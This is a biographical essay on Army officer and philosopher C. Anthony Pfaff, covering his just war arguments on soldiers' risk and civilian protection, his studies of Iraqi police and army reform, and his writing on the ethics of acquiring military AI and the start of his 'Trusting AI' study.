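# C. Anthony Pfaff: Army officer, philosopher and research director at the US Army War College

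## Training as an officer and a philosopher

C. Anthony (Tony) Pfaff is a retired US Army colonel, a Middle East specialist and a philosopher who writes on the ethics of war. In August 2026 the US Army War College described him as director of its Strategic Research and Assessment Department. *Dr. C. Anthony Pfaff*, an official biography from the college's research institute, the Strategic Studies Institute, gives his earlier title as director of the institute and of the War College's press. The biography predates the institute's reorganization, which the college announced in July 2026.

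The War College, in Carlisle, Pennsylvania, is the Army's senior school, where lieutenant colonels and colonels study strategy before taking higher posts. A resident staff also conducts and publishes research. Pfaff spent the later part of his Army career as a foreign area officer. The Army trains these officers in the languages, politics and armed forces of one region, in his case the Middle East and North Africa, and posts them to embassies and regional staffs.

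His philosophical work belongs to the just war tradition, which concerns when a state may go to war and how its soldiers may fight. The Christian version goes back to Augustine, but according to First Things' *Just War, As It Was and Is*, it became a systematic theory only with Gratian in the twelfth century and took theological form with Thomas Aquinas in the thirteenth. The tradition has two main rules for conduct in war. Discrimination requires soldiers to attack only legitimate targets, and proportionality forbids attacks whose harm outweighs the military gain. Neither rule settles how much danger soldiers must accept to reduce the danger to civilians, a problem Pfaff kept returning to for more than a decade.

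He approached it through the idea that the military is a profession whose officers, like doctors, have expert knowledge and a code of ethics on which public trust depends. Samuel Huntington gave the idea its modern form in a 1957 book. The Strategy Bridge's *From Screen to Paper* (2018) notes that officers still use the book as a starting point.

### Degrees and first postings

Pfaff studied philosophy and economics at Washington and Lee University and graduated with honors in philosophy. He earned a master's in philosophy at Stanford, concentrating on the history and philosophy of science, and held a fellowship at the university's Center for Conflict and Negotiation. He earned a second master's, in national resource management, at the Industrial College of the Armed Forces, a Defense Department school for senior officers and officials. His Strategic Studies Institute biography lists these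 degrees and a doctorate in philosophy from Georgetown.

Pfaff completed his doctorate in 2012, according to a February 2014 notice on Georgetown University's *Graduate Program* page, when he was a colonel with about twenty-five years of service. The author note in a monograph he published in April 2011 is consistent with that date, since it lists only his three earlier degrees. Neither the Georgetown notice nor the official biography names his thesis. He wrote all three works discussed below before he finished the degree.

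He began as an infantry officer. From 1987 to 1991 he served in the 82nd Airborne Division, first as a platoon leader and then as second in command of a company, and deployed with it to the Gulf War of 1990–91. From 1992 to 1995 he commanded a company and ran operations for a battalion in the 1st Armored Division. He went with that division to Macedonia for Operation Able Sentry, the American part of a United Nations mission that watched the border with Serbia to keep the Yugoslav wars from spreading. He then taught philosophy at West Point, the Army's officer academy. He had therefore served in both a conventional war and a mission without a declared enemy before he wrote about how the two differ.

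### Risk as part of the officer's duty

In January 1999 a lieutenant serving in Bosnia came to West Point to speak to cadets about to graduate. The lieutenant told the troops every day that there was "nothing there worth one of them dying for." When a cadet asked why an officer would tell soldiers that, the lieutenant replied that the battalion commander had made avoiding casualties the top-priority mission. The battalion commander then explained that his written orders from division had also put it first.

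In *Army Professionalism, the Military Ethic, and Officership in the 21st Century*, Snider, Nagl and Pfaff (1999) saw this exchange as a symptom of a profession in decline. Don Snider was a retired colonel who taught political science at West Point, and John Nagl was an armor officer on the same faculty. They called the policy "radical force protection," meaning that it put avoiding friendly casualties ahead of the mission. They asked whether an officer's ordinary duty includes risking death or whether sacrifice always goes beyond duty.

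Their answer starts from rights. If people have rights to life and liberty, somebody has an obligation to secure those rights, and states raise armies to do so against outside threats. The defense fails if the army's missions fail, so the missions carry moral weight, and an officer who accepts a commission accepts the risk that comes with them. A contract alone could not produce this obligation. A trucker who has promised delivery by a certain hour has no duty to speed over a dangerous shortcut, because the goods are not vital to the customer in the way that defense is vital to a society. The three authors compare the officer to a doctor who stays with a patient in a plague-stricken city, which is heroic but also part of a doctor's job. The duty has a limit, and a soldier who falls on a grenade to save comrades has gone beyond it.

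Snider and his co-authors argue that soldiers gain the right to kill in exchange for giving up the right not to be killed. Noncombatants of any nationality have made no such exchange, so soldiers must take extra risks to keep them alive. The obligation stops where the risk would make the mission impossible or leave the unit unable to carry out later ones. They give the example of French pilots who flew for the Allies over France in the Second World War. Bombing from high up was safe for the crews but killed many French civilians. Bombing from very low spared the civilians, but the squadrons would have lost so many aircraft that they could have managed only one or two raids. The pilots chose a height in between, which reduced civilian deaths and let them keep flying. They contrast this with the Kosovo campaign of 1999, in which American pilots flew at fifteen thousand feet to avoid ground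 fire.

Many officers objected that, although they were willing to die for the country, a mission like Bosnia served it so little that risking soldiers' lives there was itself immoral. Snider and colleagues answered that making the national interest the only test favors one's own group just as an egoist favors himself, and that under such a test dishonorable conduct could become a duty whenever it served that interest. They added that elected leaders, not officers, decide what the national interest is.

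The second answer is harder to dismiss than the first, but it can also be used against the authors. The same civilian leaders who sent troops to Bosnia had asked for as few casualties as possible. If they may decide that a mission is worth soldiers' lives, it is not obvious why they may not decide that a mission is worth none. The authors responded partly with evidence about public opinion. They argued that politicians believed Americans would not tolerate casualties, and that this belief hardened after eighteen soldiers died in Mogadishu in October 1993. But opinion research suggested that the public accepts losses when political leaders agree that an operation serves the nation and that they will see it through. The authors concluded that generals owed their civilian superiors candid advice about this, but that some were instead copying the politicians' priorities into operational orders.

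### Soldiers who have to act like police

The following year, Pfaff took up the civilian side of the problem on his own in *Peacekeeping and the Just War Tradition* (Pfaff, 2000). Soldiers and police officers both follow the maxim of using the least force necessary, but he argued that they mean different things by "necessary." The more fire soldiers put on an objective, the less resistance they meet when they advance on it, so a commander who cares about the troops asks how much force the rules allow. Police ask how little force will do. Pfaff described the soldier's problem as a tension between the "due care" owed to civilians and the "due risk" that soldiers should bear.

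He tested the soldier's version on a real incident. On 21 January 1996, somebody fired an AK-47 near an American foot patrol in Bosnia, and the soldiers took cover behind their Bradley armored vehicle. Pfaff saw three options. They could fire the Bradley's 25 mm gun toward the gunman, which was safest for them and most dangerous for anyone else in the building. They could leave cover and assault the position, which shifted the risk from bystanders to themselves. Or they could stay where they were until a local authority dealt with the gunman.

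The most restrictive rule Pfaff could find in the just war tradition was a modern version of the doctrine of double effect, which goes back to Aquinas. It permits an act with a foreseen bad effect on four conditions. The soldiers must not intend the bad effect, it must be proportionate to the military objective, it must not be the means to the good effect, and they must try to reduce it even at added risk to themselves. Firing the Bradley's gun meets the first three conditions. The fourth counts against firing, but it does not require soldiers to accept a risk that endangers the mission or the unit, and these soldiers had no way to know whether the gunman had companions or an anti-tank weapon. Pfaff concluded that even this strict rule could let them fire into a building with civilians inside. The soldiers actually stayed behind cover, and other officers both praised and criticized them for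 it.

Pfaff thought this permission made sense in war but not where peace already existed. By peace he meant that people have nonviolent ways to settle their conflicts and normally prefer them. Someone who starts shooting in such a place is a criminal who has breached the peace, and killing bystanders to stop him breaches it further. No one would let the police demolish an occupied building to get at a sniper. Police may take some chances with bystanders, as they do in a car chase, but they may not do anything they know will kill one. So peacekeepers must accept risks that soldiers in battle could lawfully pass on to civilians.

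His best illustration of the gap comes from the Los Angeles riots of 1992. Police officers and a group of marines went to a domestic dispute, and someone inside the house fired birdshot through the door. One officer shouted "cover me," meaning that the marines should aim and be ready. In the marines' training the words meant to open fire, and they fired more than two hundred bullets into the house. Nobody was hurt. Pfaff called the act immoral but took care not to blame the marines, who had acted in good faith.

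Pfaff recommended that orders tell peacekeepers to use the minimum force possible, since soldiers would go on reading "necessary" in their own way, and that training change to match. If troops could not learn both habits, the Army might need a separate peacekeeping force. He also wanted more nonlethal weapons, and even suggested that the military reconsider its limits on CS gas and on soft-lead "dum dum" bullets. Those bullets do worse damage to the person they hit but are less likely to pass through and strike somebody else in a crowd.

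The comparison with police is the argument's weak point, and Pfaff raised the problem himself. Police belong to the community they protect, whereas peacekeepers are outsiders among groups that were recently at war and may turn on them. He replied that this makes it harder to tell which situation one is in, and so affects the detailed rules, but that the principle still holds wherever a state of peace exists. The reply saves the principle, but applying it then depends almost entirely on judging whether there is peace, and Pfaff conceded that he had not settled how a commander could know. The Army's categories were little help, because its doctrine classed the Somalia operation as "peacetime" even though parts of it looked to those involved like an attempt to impose peace by force.

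### Enemies, criminals and the Afghan rules

By 2011 Pfaff was a foreign area officer who had served two tours in Iraq, and the Army had spent most of a decade in wars where it needed that judgment every day. *Resolving Ethical Challenges in an Era of Persistent Conflict* (Pfaff, 2011) starts from a complaint about the rules of engagement in Afghanistan, the orders that govern when troops may fire. A sergeant under mortar attack at night had asked for an artillery round to light up the enemy's position. Headquarters refused for fear of hurting civilians. Later, under heavy fire, he asked for an artillery strike, and headquarters refused again. He then asked for smoke to hide his unit's withdrawal. The gunners fired it but deliberately aimed a kilometer from where he wanted it, so it hid nothing.

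Pfaff asked who should bear the risk in such a war. He described three imperatives, which are to accomplish the mission, protect the force and minimize harm to civilians, and said that serving any one of them puts the other two at risk. He argued that the right balance depends on the kind of threat the adversary poses. An enemy threatens a state's sovereignty or territory, while a criminal threatens the rights of individuals. When soldiers fight enemies, the ordinary rules of war apply, and they may cause some civilian deaths as a side effect. When they fight criminals, they may not cause any civilian deaths that they foresee, and they take on a positive duty to protect the people around them, as police do.

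Pfaff thus replaced the sharp line of 2000 between war and peace with a gradual transition. As a country's police, courts and prisons grow stronger, permission to harm bystanders shrinks to nothing, and the risk moves from civilians to soldiers and police. By the same reasoning, a villager who joins in the violence may be killed, but one who knowingly helps insurgents without doing violence is a criminal whom soldiers may not target for killing. Pfaff would not give a flat verdict on the sergeant's case. He thought headquarters was right to consider the civilians, but whether it was right to refuse depended on whether the Afghan state controlled the area.

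In 2000 Pfaff wrote that soldiers could not resolve the tension simply by walking away from a mission. Under the criminal model of 2011, however, they must give up an operation that would harm civilians and find another way to the objective. Like police, they may let a suspect escape.

The other, more fundamental change was that Pfaff no longer held that soldiers trade away their right to life. He now drew on James Dubik, who had argued in 1982 that if such rights are natural, nobody can give them up. On Pfaff's new account, soldiers owe it to civilians to take extra risk because soldiers have training and equipment that reduce their danger, and civilians have neither. This is more plausible than the old exchange, especially for conscripts, but it supports only "some additional risk" and does not specify how much. Pfaff recognized the difficulty, writing that it is one thing to call the right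 to life universal and another to tell an officer that an enemy civilian's right comes before that of the officer's own soldiers.

Another objection to the criminal model is that if soldiers may not knowingly harm any bystander, they cannot attack a group that fires rockets from among civilians in territory police cannot reach. The state under attack must then fail to protect its own citizens. Pfaff, who had Hamas in mind, agreed that this would be unreasonable. Where nobody can enforce the law, he allowed soldiers to fight under the rules for enemies, provided that they direct the fighting toward conditions in which police can work. This exception is wide because insurgents tend to be strongest where the state is weakest, which leaves the strict rule to apply mainly where soldiers are least likely to be fighting.

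Much therefore depends on who decides which model applies. Pfaff recommended that the Army move decisions about force to the lowest level feasible, because a distant headquarters cannot know which families have ties to the insurgents or what a given raid is worth. He also wanted the Army to train officers in tact and patience as well as aggressiveness, and to build its own capacity to police a country after the battle and set up civil institutions there.

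## Iraq and the Gulf, from police adviser to the White House staff

Pfaff was writing partly from experience when he advised the Army to learn how to police a country after the battle. In 2005 and 2006 he was senior military adviser to the Civilian Police Assistance Training Team, which the US-led coalition had set up to rebuild Iraq's police. He held seven posts in or concerning the region before he moved to Washington, and he drew on them for much of the material in his two long studies of Iraqi forces.

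### Posts in the region and in Washington

In one of these posts, he was a United Nations observer on the border between Iraq and Kuwait. He must have served there before the American invasion of 2003, because the UN withdrew its observers just before it began. His Strategic Studies Institute biography also lists him, without dates, as the senior intelligence officer on the Iraq Intelligence Working Group. He served two tours in the Iraq war. Besides advising the police, he was deputy intelligence chief of a special operations task force, probably around the start of 2004, since he recalled talking with British soldiers in Basra that January.

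By January 2008 he was defense attaché in Kuwait. An attaché represents the US military in an embassy and reports on the host country's forces. He then handled relations with partner armies as chief of international military affairs at US Army Central, the Army's headquarters for the Middle East. In 2012 and 2013 he was defense attaché in Baghdad. American combat forces had left by then, and the jihadists who would soon call themselves the Islamic State were regaining strength.

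From 2013 to 2016 Pfaff was senior Army and military adviser to the State Department. He was to report to Secretary of State John Kerry and his staff, according to Georgetown University's *Army COL Tony Pfaff to Serve As Senior Military and Army Advisor*. He served on the Policy Planning Staff, a small office that gives the secretary longer-range advice than the regional bureaus, which handle daily business. He worked on cyber, regional military affairs, the Arab Gulf states, Iran, and reform of American aid to foreign security forces.

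That was his last active-duty post. He was later Director for Iraq on the staff of the National Security Council, the forum where the president meets cabinet secretaries and senior military leaders. A director on the staff follows one or more countries and coordinates the departments' work on them. According to a book excerpt published by the Chicago broadcaster WTTW, the staff began as the council's clerks and grew into the president's own body of advisers.

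The official biographies give no dates for Pfaff's White House post. He must have held it between 2016, when he left the State Department, and January 2020, when an author note listed it as a recent job. Al-Monitor (2017) reported in February of that year on the colonels on the new Trump administration's staff who were shaping Middle East policy. An account in Small Wars Journal names one of them, the retired lieutenant colonel Joel Rayburn, as director for Iraq, Iran, Lebanon and Syria. Pfaff's title covered only Iraq, so he may have worked alongside Rayburn or taken over part of that portfolio later.

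### Why the police fell behind the army

In July 2007 a departing division commander told Pfaff that the failure of the local police was the biggest obstacle to stability in Iraq. This surprised many observers, because the coalition had dissolved the Iraqi army in 2003 and rebuilt it from nothing but had never disbanded the police. Yet by 2006 the army was improving and the police were not. Pfaff (2008) tried to explain why in *Development and Reform of the Iraqi Police Forces*.

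The usual explanations were corruption left over from Saddam Hussein's rule, infiltration by militias, weak leadership and competition from better-armed criminals. In his foreword to the monograph, Douglas Lovelace, then director of the Strategic Studies Institute, objected that the army had faced the same problems, so they could not account for the difference. Pfaff also objected that Iraqis themselves thought bribery and torture were wrong, which left unexplained why the police kept doing both.

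His explanation draws on a distinction from the political scientist Marc Howard Ross. In some societies a person's family, sect, party and neighborhood consist of much the same people. These ties reinforce one another, and leaders can easily mobilize the group against outsiders. In other societies the ties cut across one another, so any quarrel pits people against some of their own relatives or colleagues, and conflict is harder to sustain. In Iraq the ties reinforced one another. Joining the police gave a man a tie that cut across the others, but it was weaker, so the sects fought over the police instead of finding common ground in them. As the state failed to provide security, people relied on smaller and smaller groups. Pfaff called the result a "culture of crisis," in which otherwise harmless values led to abuse.

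Hiring relatives is his clearest example. In much of the Middle East a leader gains standing by finding jobs for his family, and the custom does limited harm as long as the relatives are qualified. Iraqi leaders who feared betrayal hired people they trusted, qualified or not. Bayan Jabr, an interior minister, brought in members of his own party, who kept serving the party, and he lost the coalition's support. His successor, Jowad Bulani, brought in few loyalists and then could not push his reforms through.

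Much of this applies equally to soldiers, who also have families and sects. In Pfaff's account, the police differed from the army most clearly in who controlled them. After 2003 provincial governments, rather than the Interior Ministry, did most of the hiring and firing of police, so a party could take over the force one station at a time. In Babil province, a council influenced by Shia parties tried to replace hundreds of Sunnis who had been promised places in police training with its own loyalists. When the police chief resisted, the council voted to fire him, as the law allowed, and he kept his job only because Jabr intervened. In Amarah, after British troops left in October 2006, two Shia factions that had won the national election as allies fought each other for the city. Both had men in the police, who could not stop the fighting, and 22 civilians died.

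Insurgents and militias also hunted honest officers and their families. The Interior Ministry estimated that 12,000 police died violently between May 2003 and December 2006. Pfaff wrote that a policeman who seemed to be choosing between democratic ideals and corruption was often choosing between life and death.

He had seen police commanders deny responsibility for abuse at Site 4, a facility near the ministry where American advisers discovered that interrogators had mistreated detainees. The National Police, a force under the ministry, ran the site, but its commanders argued that they had not ordered the abuse and that the interrogators belonged to another organization. They were slow to act until US officials threatened to withhold support. Pfaff concluded that senior officers felt responsible only for what they had ordered, while their subordinates had no authority to question an order,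 so nobody had the job of preventing torture.

The courts added to the pressure because they had so little forensic evidence that a confession was often the only way to convict anyone. When British soldiers in Basra found that a police intelligence unit they had set up had torture devices, its members asked, "How else do you get a confession?" In January 2007 Iraq had 870 of the estimated 1,500 judges it needed and only 99 trained judicial investigators. Pfaff therefore expected that more judges and investigators would do a great deal to reduce torture.

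He also used a November 2006 survey by the ministry's ethics center, which he had helped found. Its figures were 93 percent for loyalty as a value, 90 percent for duty and 10 percent for justice. Officers rated their own honesty and sense of responsibility high and other people's lower, and Pfaff inferred that they knew the right standards but were unable or unwilling to meet them. The self-ratings are weak evidence for that, since people in many occupations think they behave better than their colleagues. The low figure for justice fits his account better.

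A more general weakness is that the monograph's claims about culture draw on sweeping works such as Raphael Patai's *The Arab Mind*, and much of the rest is stories from Pfaff and other advisers, who had a stake in the project. The evidence is strongest on incentives. Death threats, overloaded courts and councils with the power to fire a police chief would corrupt a police force in any culture, and Pfaff wrote that no society is immune in such circumstances.

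### What advisers could do

Pfaff told advisers to find out first whether Iraqis accepted a practice or merely put up with it. They put up with bribery and torture, so the remedy for those was to enforce the law. They accepted favoritism toward relatives, and changing that would take education and time.

This rule was hard to apply when the brother of the Babil police chief was implicated in the murder of a member of a rival party. The chief paid "blood money" to the victim's family, as custom allowed, instead of arresting his brother. A Western force would have dismissed the chief, but Pfaff thought he had kept the peace skillfully. That judgment is hard to reconcile with Pfaff's own definition of a just police force as one that respects the rights of all Iraqis, because a suspect unrelated to a police chief could not have counted on the same treatment.

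Advisers had one strong way to influence Iraqi leaders, who were used to seeking outside patrons to bring resources to their group. The coalition could reward a brave decision with equipment or threaten to withdraw its help. Pfaff set eight conditions for continued support. Those for the Iraqi side included an ethnically and religiously balanced force, continued ethics training, and an independent internal affairs office whose success the coalition would measure by arrests and prosecutions. American partners and nongovernmental organizations were to have access to every police facility. The coalition also had to train its own advisers better and visit every police station in the main population centers daily.

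The visits mattered because training alone had failed. Until 2005 the Americans had concentrated on academies and national institutions and left many provincial police without support. An adviser in Hilla described a video of militiamen cornering a police squad and demanding its weapons. The officer in charge gave in, but a new recruit pleaded with the squad to stand firm, then threw his weapon at the militia commander and walked away. Pfaff thought the outcome might have been different if the recruit had had somewhere to go for help.

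The conditions raise a difficulty that Pfaff did not resolve. He wrote that threatening to withhold support was often the most effective way to move Iraqi leaders, but that carrying out the threat discourages reform and only postpones the problem. He left the timing to each adviser's judgment. He was also asking a lot of the Iraqis. Kidnappers seized the ethics center's director, Brigadier General Osama Badri, in December 2006 and probably killed him. The center still found new staff, which Pfaff took as a reason for hope, though he noted that they also counted on the coalition's patronage.

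Advisers also had to work knowing that police they supported might use that support to commit crimes. A similar difficulty arises in proxy wars, in which a state backs others to do the fighting. Pfaff wrote about such wars in "Proxy War Ethics", an article for the *Journal of National Security Law and Policy* listed among his publications in the Atlantic Council's *C. Anthony Pfaff*.

### The army's collapse and a change of mind

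The Iraqi army, which had once made the police look bad, collapsed in 2014. It had about 193,000 soldiers, while 3,000 to 5,000 Islamic State fighters attacked Mosul, Ramadi and Fallujah. Many soldiers dropped their weapons and uniforms and fled. In *Professionalizing the Iraqi Army*, Pfaff (2020) looked for the causes in a century of history. The Strategic Studies Institute published the monograph in January 2020, when he had left the White House staff and was a research professor at the institute.

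British, Soviet and American trainers had worked with the Iraqi army, and it had lost wars after each effort. It had also overthrown the government five times between 1936 and 1968, so rulers feared it. Saddam had his security services watch one another. Nouri al-Maliki, prime minister from 2006 to 2014, created a private office that let him direct troops outside the formal chain of command.

Corruption did further damage. An Iraqi officer said that command of a battalion cost $50,000, and press reports put the price of a division as high as $2 million. Commanders who had bought their posts made the money back from funds for food, fuel and pay. They kept "ghost soldiers" on the rolls, men who did not exist or who stayed at home for part of their salary, and kept the rest of the money. In December 2014 the new prime minister, Haider al-Abadi, announced that there were 50,000 ghost soldiers.

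Pfaff nevertheless blamed the rising violence more on the government's treatment of the Sunni minority than on military failure. He had watched some of this from the embassy. In September 2013 a Sunni tribal leader told him about a raid by al-Qaeda in Iraq on the towns of Rawa and Anah. Few residents were upset, because the attackers had targeted only unpopular officials. The next day Iraqi forces reportedly arrested more than 300 Sunnis, whom judges later released for lack of evidence. In Fallujah the army's shelling made residents depend on the Islamic State for protection, which brought more shelling.

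He summed up the problem as a lack of trust. Following the economist Robert Looney, he distinguished trust based on shared family or sect, trust based on knowing someone personally, and trust that strangers extend to each other because of a role, as a lender does to a borrower. Iraq had plenty of trust based on kinship. But soldiers in an army must be able to rely on people with whom they share only a profession, and Pfaff thought that kind of trust barely existed in Iraq.

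The Counterterrorism Service, an elite force that kept its American advisers after 2011, was the exception. It took care to spare civilians in east Mosul, and Amnesty International estimated that 4,000 to 6,000 of its 8,000 troops there were killed or wounded. Pfaff took its record as evidence that an Iraqi force could limit corruption and fight well. The comparison is suggestive, but Iraq's best force had also developed while reporting directly to the prime minister, outside the ordinary chain of command, and Pfaff wanted to abolish such arrangements.

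His views had changed since 2008, when he had made a balanced mix of ethnic and religious groups a condition for supporting the police. In 2020 he wanted to drop the quotas that the Americans had set for army recruits (40 percent Shia Arabs, 30 percent Sunni Arabs and 30 percent Kurds) because mixed units had struggled to trust one another. He now thought an army could be inclusive if it treated every group fairly in its operations.

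Pfaff had also become more precise about conditions on aid, and now wanted each offer or refusal tied to a specific behavior. Before 2014 the United States had withheld intelligence from Iraq because of its ties to Iran, but had not told individual Iraqi partners what they could do to get it. He favored safeguards such as paying soldiers through individual bank accounts, which would make it harder to invent ghost soldiers. He warned against cutting off every unit with Iranian connections, since that would leave those units to Iran.

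Pfaff's expectations changed most. The police monograph ends with the hope that American and coalition support would help Iraqis achieve the kind of policing they already wanted. By 2020 he thought that no outside power could fix the Iraqi army's political and social problems and that the United States would be working on a "shoestring budget." He recommended a more modest program of training small units and preparing Iraqi forces to use American intelligence and logistics in an emergency, on the assumption that the Americans might have to come back.

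Mass protests against corruption and unemployment led Iraq's prime minister to announce his resignation in November 2019, after almost 400 deaths. In a commentary for the Atlantic Council in March 2020, Pfaff argued that Iraq was still a democracy, though a dysfunctional one. He reasoned that even parties with Iranian backing had to heed their voters, so an energized protest movement could improve the country's chances of recovery.

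### How the diagnosis held up

The best support for Pfaff's 2008 remedies comes from the National Police, the force involved at Site 4. In 2007 its units began working with American combat brigades in Baghdad. According to a United States Institute of Peace report by Robert Perito, a former American diplomat, over the next two years they won acceptance in both Sunni and Shia areas, took the name Federal Police and sent a unit to every province. This is consistent with Pfaff's argument for close partnership, but the United States was also sending thousands of extra troops to Baghdad at the time, which makes it hard to tell how much the partnership contributed. The National Police also answered to the central government, whereas the worst problems Pfaff described came from provincial control of local police.

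Another United States Institute of Peace report, which drew on interviews with ministry advisers in Iraq and Afghanistan, emphasized the American failure to reform the Interior Ministry. Pfaff, who had worked with that ministry, thought reforms at the top could have little effect while provincial governments stood between the ministry and the police. The two explanations are compatible, but the institute assigned more of the responsibility to the United States and less to Iraqi loyalties.

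The Iraqi army's collapse in 2014 counts against how he first framed the question. If the army had overcome the problems that held back the police, it should not have fallen apart for many of the same reasons within three years of the American withdrawal. The gap he set out to explain in 2008 may have come more from American support for the army than from any lasting difference between the two forces.

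Other accounts of the collapse agree with much of his 2020 diagnosis. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2016), Maliki interfered in personnel and equipment decisions and sidelined the Defense Ministry and parliament's security committee, which deprived the government of military expertise. This suggests that the collapse resulted more from one leader's choices than from an old culture, although Pfaff would reply that Maliki was repeating a pattern. An article in Lawfare attributed the collapse to a weak "will to fight." Pfaff's account helps explain that weakness, since soldiers had little reason to risk their lives for commanders who stole their food money. The article reported that the American return cost well over $14 billion and led to 270 US casualties, both combat and noncombat.

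In 2020 Pfaff predicted that the Iraqi army would probably not keep up its progress without continuous engagement by the United States and its allies. The withdrawal of the international coalition's forces is now testing that prediction. In February, Shafaq News' *Iraqi Army after US-led Coalition withdrawal* (2026) reported that the forces had left and that the army must secure the borders and deal with internal threats without relying on outside support.

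## Research professor of military ethics, and the 2023 study of trust in AI

Pfaff joined the Strategic Studies Institute in 2016 as research professor for strategy, the military profession and ethics. The date comes from a War College notice, Patton's *Dr. Anthony Pfaff examined new territory in ethics, and earned honors* (2021). If the date is right, he probably served on the National Security Council staff while he held this post rather than before.

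As research professor, Pfaff studied how senior leaders can make good ethical policy and taught an elective called Ethics and Warfare to officers who would soon advise such leaders. By November 2020, when Martin (2020) profiled him in *Army War College 'Faculty insights'*, he was a senior nonresident fellow at the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank that published much of his commentary on Iraq and Iran. He was also a distinguished senior research fellow at George Mason University's Institute for Philosophy and Public Policy. His subjects in these years included private military companies, the Arctic, drugs and implants for soldiers, and the renaming of Army bases that honored Confederate generals.

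### Moral questions at the point of purchase

In January 2020 Pfaff published two articles with nearly identical titles. *The Ethics of Acquiring Disruptive Military Technologies*, in the *Texas National Security Review*, sets out a general test for new technologies. *The Ethics of Acquiring Disruptive Technologies*, in the National Defense University's journal *PRISM*, deals with AI. The War College gave him its Madigan Award for faculty scholarship in 2021 for the *PRISM* essay. He told Patton that researchers had examined the ethics of deploying autonomous weapons, human enhancements and cyber operations, but had written little about acquiring them.

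Pfaff took his idea of disruption from the business scholar Clayton Christensen. Small hard drives at first held less and ran slower than large ones, but outsold them because they made smaller, cheaper computers possible. A disruptive technology need not be advanced, but it changes how rivals compete, which puts pressure on the rules they compete under. Stealth is not disruptive by this definition, because it improved aircraft without changing how they fight.

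The submarine was a disruptive weapon whose early models were too slow and lightly armored to take on large warships, so navies sent them against unarmed merchant ships, in violation of international law. After the First World War, Britain sought a ban on submarine warfare but failed to get one. A 1936 agreement then required submarines to see to the safety of a merchant crew before sinking the ship, but both Germany and the United States ignored it in the Second World War. Pfaff wanted governments to address the moral questions before buying a weapon, because once a war has started, the pressure to use it in whatever way works best is hard to resist.

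International law already requires states to review new weapons, but the review concerns what they owe an adversary. Pfaff also considered what a state owes its own soldiers and society. He asked whether a technology leaves soldiers able to make and answer for their own choices, spreads risk fairly, damages their health, or changes who serves and how the public regards them. He thought refusing to buy a technology also carried moral risk, because a government that lets an adversary gain a serious advantage fails in its duty to protect its citizens.

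Pfaff set three conditions: moral effect, necessity and proportionality. Moral effect means that soldiers must be able to use the technology without violating the rules of war or the rights of people on their own side. Necessity means that no workable alternative does less harm. Pfaff made this condition stricter than military planners usually do, by requiring that the technology not only provide an advantage but also prevent a disadvantage that an adversary could exploit. Albert Einstein supported the atomic bomb for this reason, because he feared a German one. An efficient option is also unnecessary if a less efficient one is adequate and breaks no rule. For example, an air force does not need to give its pilots amphetamines if it could fly as many missions by training more crews.

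Proportionality excludes a technology whose harms plainly exceed its benefits. For each foreseeable harm, however unlikely, planners must ask whether the technology would still have been worth introducing if that harm occurred. They must also have controls ready for unforeseen harms. Read literally, the test for foreseeable harms would exclude almost any powerful technology, since planners can usually imagine some unlikely disaster that outweighs the benefit. Pfaff softened the test by also asking planners to look for ways to prevent or limit the harm.

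One of his fullest examples is pyridostigmine bromide, a drug that American troops took in the Gulf War as protection against nerve agent. The Defense Department obtained a waiver to give them the drug without their consent. To assess moral effect, Pfaff used the philosopher Arthur Applbaum's principle that overriding consent is fair if it leaves nobody worse off and somebody better off. Every soldier faced about the same chance of exposure, and the expected side effects were not lethal, so a soldier who did not know his own odds would rationally take the drug.

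The case for necessity was weaker. Iraq could certainly have exploited an unprotected army, but the department justified the waiver partly by saying it had no time for testing. It had been stockpiling the drug since 1986 without collecting the data needed to judge its safety. As for proportionality, Iraq never used nerve agent, and researchers have linked the drug to long-term fatigue, headaches and cognitive problems. The department had promised to follow up with the soldiers who took it but had not fully done so by 2020.

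Pfaff called the waiver an imperfect application of Applbaum's principle but thought the principle still held. That seems generous, because soldiers can judge such a gamble only if somebody has found out roughly how bad the side effects are, and the department had neglected to do that for four years. The example better supports Pfaff's point about timing, since proper trials in the late 1980s would have removed much of the problem.

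### When nobody is to blame

The *PRISM* essay opens with Google's withdrawal from Project Maven, a Pentagon effort to use AI in intelligence and targeting. Google's employees had not wanted to be "evil," and Pfaff took the word seriously, asking whether AI weapons are always wrong to use, as chemical weapons are.

One of the main objections Pfaff considered is that military AI creates a "responsibility gap." When a conventional weapon kills the wrong person, investigators can in principle trace the error to whoever used, built or designed it. With AI, everyone involved may do their job properly and the system may still cause an unjust death. Some units in Iraq used software that recommended convoy routes based on recorded attacks. It once recommended a road where an attack then killed American soldiers. Convoys had stopped using the road because it was one of the most dangerous in the area,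 so the software had no recent attacks to count. A careful designer might have foreseen that error, so the case illustrates misplaced trust better than it illustrates a true responsibility gap.

Pfaff proposed to narrow the gap by spreading responsibility among the people who design, buy and use these systems. Commanders and operators would have to understand how a system works and be able to authorize or stop its harmful actions. Where they could not intervene, they should use it only if they could trust it to perform at least as well as human soldiers. The International Committee for Robot Arms Control, an activist group, wanted operators to have full awareness of the target area. Pfaff objected that soldiers rarely have that with the weapons they already carry. He also rejected the simpler rule of blaming the commander for whatever the machine does. He had argued in the Texas article that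 it would be unjust to officers who had done everything right and would discourage them from using the machines at all, in effect banning the machines.

The philosopher Robert Sparrow had raised a different objection, that even in war, respect for persons requires whoever kills someone to do so intentionally, knowing that the target is a person. Pfaff granted much of this. He thought it would seem wrong to let a machine sentence a defendant, even if it reached the correct verdict, because it could not put itself in the defendant's place. But he replied that if AI makes attacks more precise and puts nobody at greater risk, a state that uses it is acting for the sake of everyone affected. This is Applbaum's principle again, and it has a similar difficulty. If a machine mistakes a civilian for a fighter and a soldier would not have, that civilian is worse off. The principle can at most justify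 AI as a general policy, before anyone knows who will be hit.

### The argument of *Trusting AI*

During a 2020 exercise in which the XVIII Airborne Corps was testing AI for targeting, its commander, Lieutenant General Michael "Erik" Kurilla, asked, "How do I trust this system?" Pfaff directed a study of that question, with Christopher Lowrance, Bre Washburn and Brett Carey as researchers. For two years they observed the corps's Scarlet Dragon exercises, which included Project Ridgway, in which the corps went directly to companies for data and algorithms already on the market. Pfaff, Lowrance and colleagues (2023) published the results that February as *Trusting AI*.

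The researchers start by noting that AI experts work mostly in companies and universities, whereas the experts in the race for the atomic bomb worked inside the defense establishment. They thought nearly everyone in the military would need some understanding of AI and its data, unlike in an air force, which can be effective even though most of its members cannot fly.

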